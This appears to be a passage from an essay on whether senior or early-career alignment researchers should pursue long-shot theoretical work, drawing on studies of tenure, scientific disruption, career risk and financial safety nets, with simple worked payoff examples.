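The papers also changed. Tripodi and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the most-cited 5% in its subfield and year. Both the number of hits and their share of all papers generally fell after tenure, and a professor's most-cited paper tended to come before it. The researchers count a paper as novel if at least a tenth of the pairs of journals it cites occur together less often than they would in a randomly shuffled citation network. The share of novel papers, however, generally rose over the period, and a professor's most novel paper tended to come after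 tenure. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) says that professors "almost always" published their most novel article after tenure, which is much stronger than the tendency in the study.

About two thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one old one. But nearly all professors kept working on at least one earlier topic, so hardly any bet everything on a new idea. Trying a new subject while publishing steadily in an old one is far safer than spending five years only on a theory of agents.

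Roughly 5,000 of the professors started a new topic after tenure, and their post-tenure papers on new topics were hits more often than those on old topics. This comparison leaves out everyone who tried a new topic and never published on it, which may partly explain why the result seems to conflict with the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found. The old topics may also have had fewer good questions left. The professors' hit rate was highest for their work on those same old topics before tenure.

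Tripodi and colleagues say that their results are correlational. Output changes abruptly at tenure, but novelty rises gradually, with no obvious break there. The same gradual rise would appear if professors became more adventurous as they gained experience, met more collaborators or found it easier to raise money. The rise remains after adjusting for year and subfield, so a general increase in the novelty of papers doesn't fully explain it. Tripodi told Kellogg Insight that organisations that want innovation should provide "a certain degree of security". That advice is plausible, but the study can't show that security caused the novelty.

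The novelty measure is also a poor way to identify long shots. A biologist who cites a physics journal for a routine method may score as novel, while a mathematician who spends years on a new definition of "goal" and cites the usual mathematics journals may not. Projects that end without a paper never enter the data. In mathematics, where output falls after tenure, some of the decline could come from failed attempts at very hard problems, and some from researchers attempting fewer papers.

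Studies of grants give mixed evidence on how senior researchers respond to more support. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Veugelers and co-authors found early-career researchers who won a grant were more likely to do risky work than unsuccessful applicants, but found no such effect among advanced researchers. One possible reason is that a tenured professor with a working laboratory already has most of the freedom a grant would provide. In Japan, by contrast, work from competitively funded projects was more novel than work from internal block funding among high-status scientists, but less novel among low-status scientists.

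### Why economists wrote fewer highly cited papers

Evidence from economics is less encouraging about tenure. Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied people who had spent time in the top 50 economics and finance departments in the United States. Their main sample has 980 professors, each with at least five years of data before tenure and ten years after. They call the 10% most cited papers of each year "home runs" and the 10% least cited "bombs".

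Publications fell by about 30% in the two years after tenure and by another 15% over the next eight. Home runs also fell by about 30% in those first two years, but over the next eight they fell by another 35%, while bombs became 35% more common. A paper had about a 20% chance of being a home run in the year of tenure and a 15% chance ten years later.

Some of the early decline would be expected even if professors didn't change their behaviour, because departments tend to grant tenure just after a run of successes, and few people can keep such a run going. But home runs kept falling for years afterwards. Professors who started at the ten most prestigious universities showed the same pattern. A group whose papers had all had at least ten years to collect citations did too, so slow recognition doesn't seem to explain the result.

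Brogaard and colleagues also tested whether professors were simply busier after tenure, when they chair departments, sit on committees and take on consulting work. Busy professors should drop their least promising projects first, which would reduce bombs and leave home runs roughly steady. Instead, home runs fell and bombs rose.

Brogaard and colleagues then checked whether professors branched out after tenure, and found no increase in new co-authors, new journals or new subject areas. This seems to contradict the larger study, in which two thirds took up a new topic, but the two studies may define branching out differently. Brogaard and colleagues counted papers in 51 economics and finance journals and sorted those journals into broad areas such as labour economics. A labour economist with a new question about wages wouldn't count as branching out, and one who began to publish at computer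 science conferences would seem to have published less.

Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists took fewer risks after tenure and that the quality of their work fell. The conclusion about quality is easier to accept. If the average quality of their papers had stayed the same, taking fewer risks should have reduced both home runs and bombs, and taking more risks should have increased both. Instead, home runs fell and bombs rose, which looks mainly like a fall in quality.

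An earlier draft, *Why do we tenure?* (2016), reported much the same patterns. Its abstract, quoted in Greenspun's *Academic tenure leads to reduction in quantity and quality of work* (2016), says the decline "points to tenure incentivizing less effort in publishing". Two years later, the same economists' main explanation was risk rather than effort, though the citation counts are consistent with both.

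### Is it risk or slack?

In a 2018 reply, Mixon points out that the decline could be a sign of more risk-taking. Risky projects fail more often, so professors who switch to them should produce fewer successful papers. By that reasoning, Brogaard and colleagues might have concluded that tenure encouraged risk-taking, as its defenders hoped.

It is hard to tell from publication records whether professors work less after tenure or take more risks. Suppose that in the five years before tenure, each professor in two groups of 1,000 publishes ten papers, two of them highly cited. After tenure, professors in the first group work half as hard, and each publishes five papers, one of them highly cited. Those in the second group keep working at full effort but spend half their time on a long shot with a 2% chance of a major discovery. They spend the other half on their usual research, and each also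 publishes five papers, one of them highly cited.

The idle group ends up with 1,000 highly cited papers and the bold group with 1,020. A real study couldn't distinguish that difference from noise, even though the bold group has made 20 major discoveries and the idle group none. Brogaard and colleagues found a similar decline with a stricter threshold, the most-cited 5%, but that still includes far too many papers to isolate major discoveries.

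Mixon's argument can also explain the bombs if professors publish minor papers from failed projects. But it doesn't show that they did, and a professor who has stopped caring about quality would publish weak papers too.

Mixon also looked for a direct sign of effort in the number of people economists thank for comments on their drafts, since someone who collects more comments has probably worked harder to improve the paper. In his data, this kind of effort seems to increase over a career, if it changes at all. But he concedes that well-known professors are invited to present their work more often, and each audience gives them more people to thank. They could therefore gather more comments without trying any harder.

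To tell risk-taking from slack, researchers would need to know what professors attempted, including projects that never led to a paper. Grant proposals, dated notes, or yearly accounts of abandoned work would help. Time diaries could show whether people were working fewer hours. Researchers could also follow a large group for twenty or thirty years and count only the largest successes, which should be more common if professors are taking long shots and rarer if they are working less. Even then, they would need some professors to get tenure earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their research, and universities rarely decide tenure that way.

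A funder who gives a senior alignment researcher five years of freedom would like to know how the time was spent. The monthly notes suggested earlier for newcomers would work here too. A senior researcher who resents writing them may be asking for more trust than the evidence on tenure supports.

### A reputation is also something to lose

Tenure protects a professor's salary but not their standing among colleagues. In Lukyanov's model, researchers with high reputations can be especially cautious. He expects less caution in fields where safe work already reveals how good a researcher is, presumably because avoiding a risky project does little to protect a reputation there.

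Incremental alignment work shows much more about a researcher's engineering and experimental skill than about whether they could find a new theory of agents. If Lukyanov is right, a well-regarded experimenter may hesitate to look for one, because a public failure would raise doubts that another good experiment would not. This would help explain why the researchers with the most protection don't always take the riskiest bets.

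Senior researchers at companies and nonprofits usually have established reputations but no tenure. Demski was well known when MIRI closed his team, but he still had to look for funding. A senior post at an AI company pays much more than one at a university, but the company can end a project whenever it stops believing in it. These researchers have the experience and reputation that the argument for senior bets relies on, but they may need savings to make up for the lack of a guaranteed job.

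### There aren't many of them

The most obvious objection is that alignment has few tenured professors to take these bets. Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, so even a researcher who joined at the start has had only about a decade there. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". That gave young academics who wanted tenure a good reason to study something else.

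Today's newcomers would have to wait years for tenure. Among the professors Tripodi and colleagues studied, 85% got tenure between 6 and 14 years after their doctorate. A student who finishes a doctorate at the end of 2026 could therefore expect to get tenure, and the freedom to pursue a long shot, between 2032 and 2040. That would be of little use to alignment researchers who expect very capable AI sooner.

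Because experienced researchers are scarce, they could account for a small share of the field's successes even if they are the best individual choices for long shots. In the example with four ordinary steps, an experienced researcher was twice as likely as a newcomer to succeed. If a field had twenty newcomers for each experienced researcher and everyone attempted a long shot, the newcomers would produce ten times as many successes.

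One reply is to recruit established researchers from other fields. Transformer reports that safety research is gaining ground as the idea of transformative AI becomes more mainstream. The Alignment Project funds work in many disciplines, and Levine wrote his survey for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. These recruits can be cheap because universities already pay their salaries. A tenured mathematician can spend two years on an open problem without needing a funder to replace their income.

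Commenters in the exchange Braun began doubted how well this works. One thought that good judgement about research in another field doesn't imply much judgement about alignment. Senior newcomers can also bring mistaken ideas, such as a psychologist's assumption that an AI system's motives will resemble a person's. The pivot penalty is another reason for caution. A professor of logic who works on theorems about agents moves a shorter distance than one who takes up neural networks, and can probably use more of what they already know.

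### Managers with settled opinions

The experienced people in alignment are already busy supervising fellows, running teams, reviewing grant applications and deciding whom to hire. One commenter in the exchange tried to think of who should judge ambitious proposals and kept arriving at "the same 10-20 people I wish were doing everything". If one of them works only on a theory for three years, the field loses a manager and a reviewer as well as an experimenter.

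If a senior researcher gives up mentoring for a long shot, the loss could be large. Employers told interviewers that many research agendas were short of people to manage junior staff, and by one account each of those agendas could take on more than a hundred extra experimenters if it had the managers and the money. A mentor who takes four fellows twice a year would supervise 24 in three years. If that mentor spent the three years on a long shot instead, it would have to be worth more than the help those fellows would have received, allowing for the chance that other mentors could take some of them.

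Even so, some experienced researchers may be more useful outside management. Someone can be excellent at finding research problems and mediocre at running a team, and good managers are easier to hire than people with rare scientific judgement. An organisation that hires one more manager to take over a senior theorist's meetings may free the theorist to work on a long shot. The choice also needn't be all or nothing, since nearly all professors kept an old topic going alongside anything new.

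Seniority may also narrow the bets people are willing to make. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on one approach has friends, students and a reputation that depend on it, and may choose long shots that would vindicate it. A newcomer who thinks the whole approach is confused has less to lose by saying so. There is also some evidence that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as they age.

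But a long shot also requires persistence when other people are unimpressed, and strong opinions help with that. Karikó kept believing in messenger RNA through years of rejected grants. To outsiders, she would have looked much like a scientist who refuses to abandon a bad idea. The professors' record on new topics is also mildly reassuring. Settled views evidently didn't stop two thirds of them from trying something new, although the data can't show how far they questioned their old assumptions.

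### When a student does the risky work

A professor's tenure may not protect the junior researchers who take the risk. Tripodi and colleagues note that professors in laboratory fields recruit doctoral students and postdocs and work extensively with them. These junior researchers spend their days running the project's experiments, and if it fails, a student has to look for a job with a thin record.

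Professors and their students face very different odds. Suppose a professor gives each of six students a long-shot project with a 15% chance of success. The professor has a 62% chance that at least one project works, and a single striking result may be enough to make the laboratory famous. Each student still has an 85% chance of failure, so on average about five of the six will finish without the result they hoped for.

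The professor in this example looks bold but is well diversified, while the students carry nearly all of the risk. Studies that count a professor's novel papers can't show this because they don't track the students who leave. Nobody seems to have measured how much students lose when a supervisor's risky project fails. Measuring this would require tracking everyone who joined a laboratory, including those who never published.

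Students get some protection from a good supervisor, who can stop a hopeless project early and explain to an employer that the idea failed for interesting reasons. But alignment employers largely discount ordinary academic references, so a professor they know and trust can protect a student much better than an equally eminent one from outside the field. The professor has also seen many long shots fail, while a student may not have seen any and may agree to one without understanding the odds.

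The problem should be smaller in mathematics, where teams are small and more people write papers alone. A tenured mathematician working on a theory of agents is likely to do much of the thinking themselves, so the person with the secure job also bears the risk. But output in mathematics drops after tenure, which makes it hard for a funder to tell a professor who is struggling with a deep problem from one who has lost interest.

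Professors can divide the work so that students carry less of the risk. In a project on what it means for an AI system to have a goal, for example, the professor could look for the general definition while the student proves a theorem about a simple class of systems. If the definition turns out to be wrong, the student may still be able to publish the theorem.

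## Should early-career researchers take the bets instead?

If a risky project works, a student may have thirty years to build on the result, while a professor near retirement has little time left to do so.

Labour economists make a similar argument about first jobs. Miller (1984), in *Job Matching and Occupational Choice*, modelled workers who learn how well a job suits them by doing it. He showed that young and inexperienced workers do best to start in jobs where the risk comes from uncertainty that a trial can settle. Someone who tries surgery at 25 can practise it for forty years if they have a talent for it, or do something else if they don't. Selling ice cream is also risky because income depends on the weather, but one wet summer doesn't help predict the next, so there is no special reason to try it young.

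An early trial has what economists call option value, because the researcher can continue only if it works. In a hypothetical career of five equal periods, safe work yields 1 unit per period of whatever the researcher cares about, such as income or useful results. A risky direction has a 20% chance of yielding 4 units per period and otherwise yields 0, and the researcher learns which after trying it for one period.

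A researcher who had to choose one direction for a whole career would choose safe work, which is worth 5 in total, over the risky direction, which is worth 4 on average. But a researcher who can switch does better by trying the risky direction first. It has a 20% chance of succeeding and producing 4 in each of the five periods, for a total of 20. If it fails, the researcher gets nothing in the first period and switches to safe work, which produces 1 in each of the other four. The average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2. In the last period, there is no time left to use a success, so trying the risky direction is worth only 0.8 on average, compared with 1 for safe work.

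The argument for betting early depends on being able to return to safe work if the bet fails, which the example has so far assumed. Suppose instead that failure shuts the researcher out of the field with probability q, and that anyone shut out earns nothing afterwards. The early bet is then worth 7.2 − 3.2q, which beats safe work only if q is below about 0.69. If exclusion is certain, the bet's value falls back to 4, the same as if the researcher could never switch.

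It is also mainly an argument about the researcher's own career. If a 64-year-old finds the right definition of a goal, others can use it for as long as they need, and the field has little reason to care how many years she has left. Her age matters more to the field if the discovery opens up further work that she is the best person to do.

### Can a newcomer come back?

People who give career advice disagree about this. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do a lot of good, asked people whose work it respected how cautious talented young people should be. It published their replies in *Anonymous answers* without endorsing them.

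One adviser thinks returning is easy, at least in the United States, where new graduates can "basically do anything for a couple of years" and then go to a top law or business school. The adviser says that later employers look only at the school, and that a story about a crazy nonprofit that failed may even help an applicant stand out. For someone with that option, q is close to zero as far as their own career is concerned.

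But the reset leads into law or business. An alignment researcher who uses it escapes the career damage, but the field loses them unless they go into something like AI policy. A research doctorate is a less reliable reset because the people who select doctoral students do care what applicants have done. As described earlier, applicants from another discipline already do worse in admissions.

Another adviser tells academics to limit their risks, because academia already has a very high failure rate and someone who leaves it, or even hints to a supervisor that they might, will find it hard to get back in. The adviser is also sceptical of working alone. They guess that fewer than one in a thousand successful academics in their field could manage it, and that more of the people who try drop out before their first faculty job.

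Others say it depends on the person. One adviser says that exceptionally talented people can take risks, because those who have worked with them will recommend them for something else if a project fails. The same adviser says that people unsure whether they qualify should consider how many of their current colleagues would call them one of the most amazing people those colleagues know, and that anyone else needs a solid back-up plan. Another says that people who want influence in government should start with something mainstream to build credibility and connections. Another says that people misjudge risk in both directions. Some leave a good job for a startup and can't go back when it closes, while others never take the risk even though they have little to lose.

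The advisers disagree partly because they have different goals in mind. One argues that a 1 in 20 chance of a huge impact doesn't appeal to most people, including the adviser, so too few people probably try for one. That is a reason to want more people to take long shots, but it doesn't make failure easier for them to recover from. 80,000 Hours also chose people with impressive careers, which leaves out anyone who took a huge risk at 23 and never recovered.

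Data on long careers give some reason for caution. Researchers at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań tracked the publications of 320,564 scientists who had published for at least 25 years. According to Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026), very few of those with low early output rose to the top of their field. A researcher who publishes nothing for three years could easily start in the low group. But most of that group probably hadn't spent their early years on a long shot, and a researcher can return to useful work without becoming one of the most productive in the field. The sample also excludes anyone who left early, so it can't be used to estimate q.

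The near-miss study of NIH applicants comes closer. A narrow rejection raised the chance of leaving by about an eighth, far below the 69% at which the early bet stops being worthwhile, although those scientists had lost a grant rather than three years of work. For alignment, q probably varies widely among newcomers. A fellow whose mentor can explain the failure to an employer should find it much easier to return than someone who spent the same period working alone.

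### Do younger scientists overturn more ideas?

Newcomers would have another reason to bet if they were more likely than their seniors to succeed. In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scientists who had each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. Steimer (2026) explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that scientists' papers become more novel but less disruptive with academic age, the number of years since their first publication.

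A paper is novel in this sense if it draws on earlier work from areas that other papers rarely connect. It is disruptive to the extent that later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, since it then seems to have replaced that work. The usual measure of disruption is D = (i − j) / (i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, j is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite only its references. If i is 10, j is 2 and k is 8, the score is 8 / 20, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

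About a quarter of early-career researchers write a paper that ranks among the most disruptive 10%. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing one falls sharply with academic age in every field studied. These figures appear in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026), a critique of the *Science* study.

Scientists also cite older work as they age. Their average reference gets about a month older with each year of their career. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier draft by Cui, Wu and Evans that used a different sample, found that the average reference was eight years old at the start of a career and twelve after forty years. Scientists seem to hold on to the ideas they met as students. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first paper, according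 to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site.

Disruption is closer than novelty to what a theorist of agents hopes to achieve. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, give the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Any young logician might have cited its seven references, so it would look conventional on the novelty measure. But Turing, who was 24 when the paper appeared, gave a precise account of what it means to compute something, and modern computing rests on it. Someone who gave an equally precise account of what it means to have a goal would have a similar kind of success. Turing is an exception, however. Across 41 million papers, Li and colleagues found that new methods were more often disruptive than theories, which tended to be novel but rarely displaced earlier work.

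#### Problems with the score

The disruption score may not measure originality at all. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper can score well with very few citations. It scores 0.33 if two later papers cite it without citing any of its references and a third cites both it and one of its references. They re-analysed the study's data by country and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%. China had 26.9%, although its researchers had about the same average academic age. One explanation they offer is that scientists in small or poorly funded systems cite local work instead of internationally known papers.

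The length of a paper's reference list also affects its disruption score. According to *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), the average score turns negative at about 11 or 12 references, because a longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it. If scientists cite more papers as they get older, their scores could fall even if their ideas stayed just as original.

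Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested eight versions of the disruption score on 10.7 million papers. They measured how often a paper honoured by a prize or similar distinction scored higher than a randomly chosen one. On average across five groups of honoured papers, the honoured paper had the higher standard score only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, but it had more citations 95% of the time. The standard score did better on work that won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, at 63%, though there were only 35 such papers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prizewinning papers and disruptive papers aren't the same.

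*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) supports the score with a survey in which 20 scholars named disruptive papers in their fields. Every paper they called the most disruptive also scored as disruptive. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also finds the decline with age using several other citation measures. So senior scientists' papers probably displace earlier citations less often, but this is weak evidence that a particular newcomer is more likely to find a new idea.

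#### Who is still in the data

Weaker scientists also tend to leave early, so the senior scientists in any sample are an unusually able group. *Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023) adjusted for this in 5.6 million biomedical articles by comparing scientists with their own younger selves. After the adjustment, the average quality of papers, measured by citations, declines from the start of a career instead of rising and then falling. Papers by the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than papers by the most experienced, or 65% of the average. Older authors also used fewer new scientific concepts in their text, which is evidence of ageing that doesn't depend on the disruption score.

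This supports newcomers less than it seems to. Yu and colleagues also found that the quality of a scientist's best work changes little over a career, and someone taking a long shot cares far more about their best work than their average. A typical young researcher is also less able than a typical senior one, because the less able haven't left yet. A funder who moves money from senior to young researchers therefore backs people at a better point in their careers but runs a higher risk of choosing someone who isn't very good.

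Selection can also exaggerate what young scientists achieve. If an early breakthrough helps someone stay in science, scientists with forty-year careers will have had more early breakthroughs than newcomers in general. And in biomedicine, the first author is often a student in a senior scientist's laboratory, so the supervisor may deserve some of the credit for a striking early paper.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, also test whether disruptive papers last. They studied 206,130 scientists with careers of more than 40 years and looked for papers that displaced earlier work and were not later displaced themselves. The chance of writing one rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% by year 40. Among Nobel laureates, first disruptive papers were most common about six years earlier in a career than prizewinning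 papers.

The exceptions were computer science and mathematics, the fields closest to alignment, where lasting disruption also became less common with age. Deng and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs in these fields may depend more on individual insight than on experience, resources or reputation. This is probably the best evidence for letting newcomers try theoretical long shots, though it is still based on citations.

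Part of the senior scientists' advantage in the other fields may be fame. Among papers with similar disruption scores, those by senior scientists attracted more citations and more attention in the news and on social media. A newcomer with an equally good idea may have more trouble getting others to build on it.

#### Age or job?

If young scientists are bolder, the cause may be their position rather than their age. Steimer notes that senior scientists run laboratories, sit on committees and review papers, which leaves them less time to keep up with new research. The 2008 essay *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* makes a similar point about Einstein, who did his most radical work as a patent clerk, when he had no reputation to protect and nobody expected him to follow scientific fashion. A senior alignment researcher who hands over their meetings and moves to an unfamiliar problem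 might recover some of that freedom.

Failure can still harm researchers who have no reputation to lose. As in the hiring example, an unexplained blank record hurts a newcomer much more than it does someone with strong earlier work. Einstein could risk being ignored because he already had a job.

### What inexperience costs

The main objection to newcomers taking these bets is that they don't yet know which long shots are good. This is why Ngo advises junior researchers to get hands-on experience first.

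In the five-period example, inexperience matters much more if failure is hard to recover from. If a researcher can certainly return after failing, the early bet is worth taking at any chance of success above about 6%, so a newcomer could choose quite badly and still benefit from taking it. If failure has a 50% chance of ending the career, the bet needs a success rate of at least 17%. If inexperience halves the newcomer's chance of success from 20% to 10%, the bet is worth taking only if the risk of failure ending the career is below about 17%.

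The example also assumes that one period is enough to recognise a failure, which is rarely true of long shots in alignment. With the original 20% chance of success, the bet is worth 6.4 to a researcher who needs two periods to see that an idea is hopeless. It is worth 4.8, less than safe work, to one who needs four. Newcomers are likely to be slow to recognise failure, because they haven't seen many ideas fail and can't easily tell a hard problem from an impossible one.

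A mentor who can recognise a hopeless project early makes the bet safer, and a newcomer who works alone loses that protection.

An early failure may also make it harder for early-career researchers to find a mentor later. Mentors have few places, and an applicant with a recent paper is easier to choose than one with an abandoned theory. Missed training reduces the value of all the work that follows. In the example, a researcher who is certain to return but produces 30% less for the rest of their career loses as much, on average, as one with a 30% chance of exclusion. If a newcomer faces that 30% loss on top of a 40% chance of exclusion, the bet is worth about 5.3, barely more than safe work.

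Mentors can have their own stake in the outcome. A student who thinks a whole approach to alignment is confused may need guidance from people who have spent ten years on it. In their earlier draft, Cui and colleagues found that when scientists contrast their work with someone else's, the other person tends to be younger. But their classifier treated any citation that contrasted or compared two papers as criticism, and many such comparisons are friendly.

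One adviser interviewed by 80,000 Hours recommends that young people think mostly about what they will learn and whom they will work with. The adviser says a less established place full of great people is usually better than a large, prestigious institution. A newcomer set on long-shot research could follow this advice by joining a small theory group. The work might be just as likely to fail, but several competent people would have seen how the newcomer did it.

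### If AI leaves little time

Miller's young workers can expect to benefit from a good match for decades. Many alignment researchers doubt they have that long, because AI systems may soon do most research better than people can. The table extends the example to shorter careers and assumes that researchers can always return after a failure. "Quick bet" is the original risky direction. "Slow bet" has the same odds but yields nothing in the first period, even if it succeeds. "Record first" means spending one period on papers that lead to a better job but have no other value, then earning 1.5 per period.

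| Periods left | Safe work | Quick bet | Slow bet | Record first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Every bet beats safe work when five periods are left, but only the quick bet does when two are left. With less time remaining, a reputation is worth less, so the thin record from a failed bet is less of a worry. However, a slow long shot also needs time to produce results, so it loses its value at almost the same point as reputation does.

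A researcher who doesn't know how much time is left can use the average. If one period and five periods are equally likely, the values are those in the row for three periods. The quick bet is then clearly best, the slow bet is slightly better than safe work, and building a record first makes no difference.

In the example, newcomers can accept less risk of exclusion from the field when timelines are short, even though they have less left to miss. With five periods left, the quick bet is worth taking at up to a 69% chance of exclusion. With two left, the limit falls to 50%, because a success brings benefits for too little time to make up for a higher risk.

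MIRI's leaders doubted that slow theoretical work would produce results in time, but Resolution, which works on automating alignment research, has since taken it up. If AI systems can do most of the proving, a definition that would have taken ten years to develop and test might take two. But the same systems might also find the definition without an early-career researcher's help, which would make years of human effort less likely to matter.

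AI also changes the value of safe work. AI can more easily take over making small improvements to a sparse autoencoder, which can be checked with standard measurements, than resolving a dispute about what a goal is. In the example, the risky direction is worth 0.8 on average in a single period. If automation cuts the value of a person's safe work below that, the bet is worth taking at any age, even in the last period, and early-career researchers no longer have a special reason to take it.

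The timelines could be wrong. Someone who is 25 in 2026 and neglects her record because she expects human research to stop mattering by 2032 could be 31 with a thin CV and more than thirty years of work ahead. She can limit that risk by choosing a bet that will succeed or fail within a year or two, such as one of the open problems in Levine's survey, and leaving the full theory of agents for later.

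## How much does financial security change the decision?

A researcher's age or job title doesn't show how long they can go without pay. Someone two years out of university may have savings from a well-paid first job, no children, and parents who would take them in, while an established researcher may have a mortgage, two children and no savings. Demski was already well known when he asked readers for money in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He hoped to do his research more openly from then on but said this might depend on his future employer, whereas with enough savings he could have decided for himself.

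### How long savings last

A researcher with $60,000 in savings who spends $4,000 a month can go 15 months without income. They can't spend all of that time on a long shot, because if it fails they will need money to live on while they look for work. If they keep six months of savings for the job search, they have nine months for the project.

| Savings | Monthly spending | Total runway | Left for the project |
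| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60,000 | $4,000 | 15 months | 9 months |
| $60,000 | $3,000 | 20 months | 14 months |
| $60,000 | $7,000 | 8.6 months | 2.6 months |
| $168,000 | $4,000 | 42 months | 36 months |

Cutting spending by a quarter gives the researcher over 50% more time for the project. Someone who supports a family on $7,000 a month has less than three months, which is barely enough to learn that a problem is hard. Even without problems at home, a three-year project costs $168,000.

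The job search may also take longer than six months. In the experiment with fictitious software engineers, failed founders needed about three applications to get as many callbacks as startup employees got from two. If an odd work history lengthened a job search in the same proportion, a six-month search would take nine, and the first researcher would have only six months for the project. A researcher who spends part of the reserve on the project because the idea seems close to working may later have to take the first job on offer.

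Savings can't replace training. Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that people need years of technical study before they can make progress on the hardest problems. If he is right, a beginner with nine months of savings would run out of money before finishing that study.

### When is the gamble worth it?

One analysis of mid-career moves into AI safety treats the decision as a bet, using the example of a software engineer in her mid-thirties who has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in the field. Let n be the number of suitable jobs that come up each year, p her chance of getting each one, G the total value to her of getting one, and c what she would lose in a year without work. G covers pay, donations and the good she would do, compared with staying in her old job, with later years counting for less. The search is worth starting if n × p × G is greater than c.

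In the analysis, six months costs her $25,000, so c is $50,000 a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that 24 suitable jobs come up each year and that getting one is worth $100,000 to her. She breaks even if her chance of getting each job is about 2.1%. At those odds she has only a 22% chance of finding a job within six months, so a bet that usually fails can still be reasonable.

Her savings don't appear in the formula. They limit how long she can keep looking, but they don't affect whether a month of looking is worth what it costs. According to this model, someone with $25,000 in savings and someone with $25 million should make the same choice.

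That result follows from the model's assumptions. The model ignores risk aversion and treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, rich or poor. It also assumes that she goes straight back to her old job if she fails, and that rejection by one employer doesn't make rejection by the next more likely. The analysis describes these last two assumptions as optimistic. It also deals with applications to existing organisations, which are quicker to resolve than a search for a theory of agents.

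Financial security matters a great deal without the first assumption. Suppose each doubling of a person's savings adds the same amount of satisfaction, and a nine-month project costs a researcher $36,000. A researcher whose savings fall from $60,000 to $24,000 loses about fifteen times as much satisfaction as one whose savings fall from $600,000 to $564,000. If both care equally about the result, the poorer one needs about fifteen times the chance of success before the project seems worthwhile.

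Financial security also depends on future earnings, not only savings. A 25-year-old who can return to software engineering has forty years of wages ahead, so losing $36,000 now may not hurt for long. A 58-year-old with the same savings and no obvious job to return to is in a much weaker position.

The same analysis shows why the field may encourage gambles that are bad for the people who take them. When someone fails, they lose wages and savings, but the rest of the field loses only the donations and useful work they would otherwise have contributed. If a few candidates are vastly better than everyone else, the field gains from persuading many people to try, even though most will fail. If candidates are fairly similar, the field soon loses more from extra attempts than it gains. Nobody has measured which is true. People without savings have the most to lose when they are encouraged on the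 basis of the field's losses alone. They could instead donate what they would have spent, and according to the analysis, $25,000 given to a safety organisation does some good for certain.

### Paying one's own way

Some people in alignment think those who attempt the hardest problems should ideally be able to support themselves. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one commenter wrote that such work takes people who are creative, independent, exceptionally driven and willing to spend years without legible output. Another was sceptical, partly because the famous examples are all people who succeeded. The sceptic would still probably like such people to work on the hard problems if they can fund themselves or make their work legible as they go. The sceptic added that they should know they are gambling and be prepared for the most likely outcome, that "it just doesn't work out".

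A third participant raised a problem they couldn't solve. If it takes years before others can recognize good work, funders can't easily tell whom to support. Researchers who pay their own way would avoid this problem because they don't have to convince funders.

Researchers who fund themselves also lose the benefit of being turned down. Someone with ten years of savings can spend all ten on an idea that an expert would have rejected in a month. In the five-period example from the previous section, the risky bet was worth less than safe work to anyone who needed four periods to recognise a failure. Large savings let a researcher survive being that slow, but they may also make it more likely, because the researcher never has to justify continuing to anyone.

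The two options in the sceptic's advice also protect against different losses. Savings help pay the rent while the work is illegible, and legible work helps with the job search afterwards. Someone whose savings would last nine months needs both protections more than someone who never has to work again.

### Does a safety net make people bolder?

The best evidence that career risk holds people back comes from a study of Canadian mothers. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, examined a reform that extended how long women could take leave after childbirth and still return to their old jobs, from an average of about 30 weeks to at least 52. Only mothers who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 qualified for the longer leave.

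Gottlieb and colleagues took parents whose first child was born within 60 days of the cutoff and used the 2006 census to see which of them had become self-employed. Mothers on either side of the cutoff should have been much alike apart from the leave they were offered, because the provinces didn't start announcing the longer leave until November 2000, when all these women were already pregnant. The researchers used fathers as a check, since few fathers took leave under either set of rules, but a change in taxes or the economy at the turn of the year would have affected them too.

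The longer leave raised the share of mothers who were self-employed five years later by 1.9 percentage points, a large effect given that only 4.2% of the mothers in the sample were self-employed. The reform also increased the number of women who had incorporated their businesses, hired staff and earned more than the median, so the effect was not limited to hobbies.

Other explanations fit less well. If a year at home had simply made women rethink their lives, more of them should also have moved to jobs in other industries, and they didn't. The effect was concentrated among the women for whom a guaranteed job was worth most, those from industries where people who leave to start a business and then come back take a large pay cut. The new businesses tended to be in industries that need little capital or where many firms fail, so being able to try one at little financial cost was especially useful.

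The government also extended income support from 25 weeks to 50, at 55% of normal pay up to a limit. Gottlieb and colleagues found that longer income support had little effect by itself, but they can't rule out that people need some income before a job guarantee makes them bolder. They describe a French reform that also brought in new entrepreneurs, by letting unemployed people keep their benefits when they started a business.

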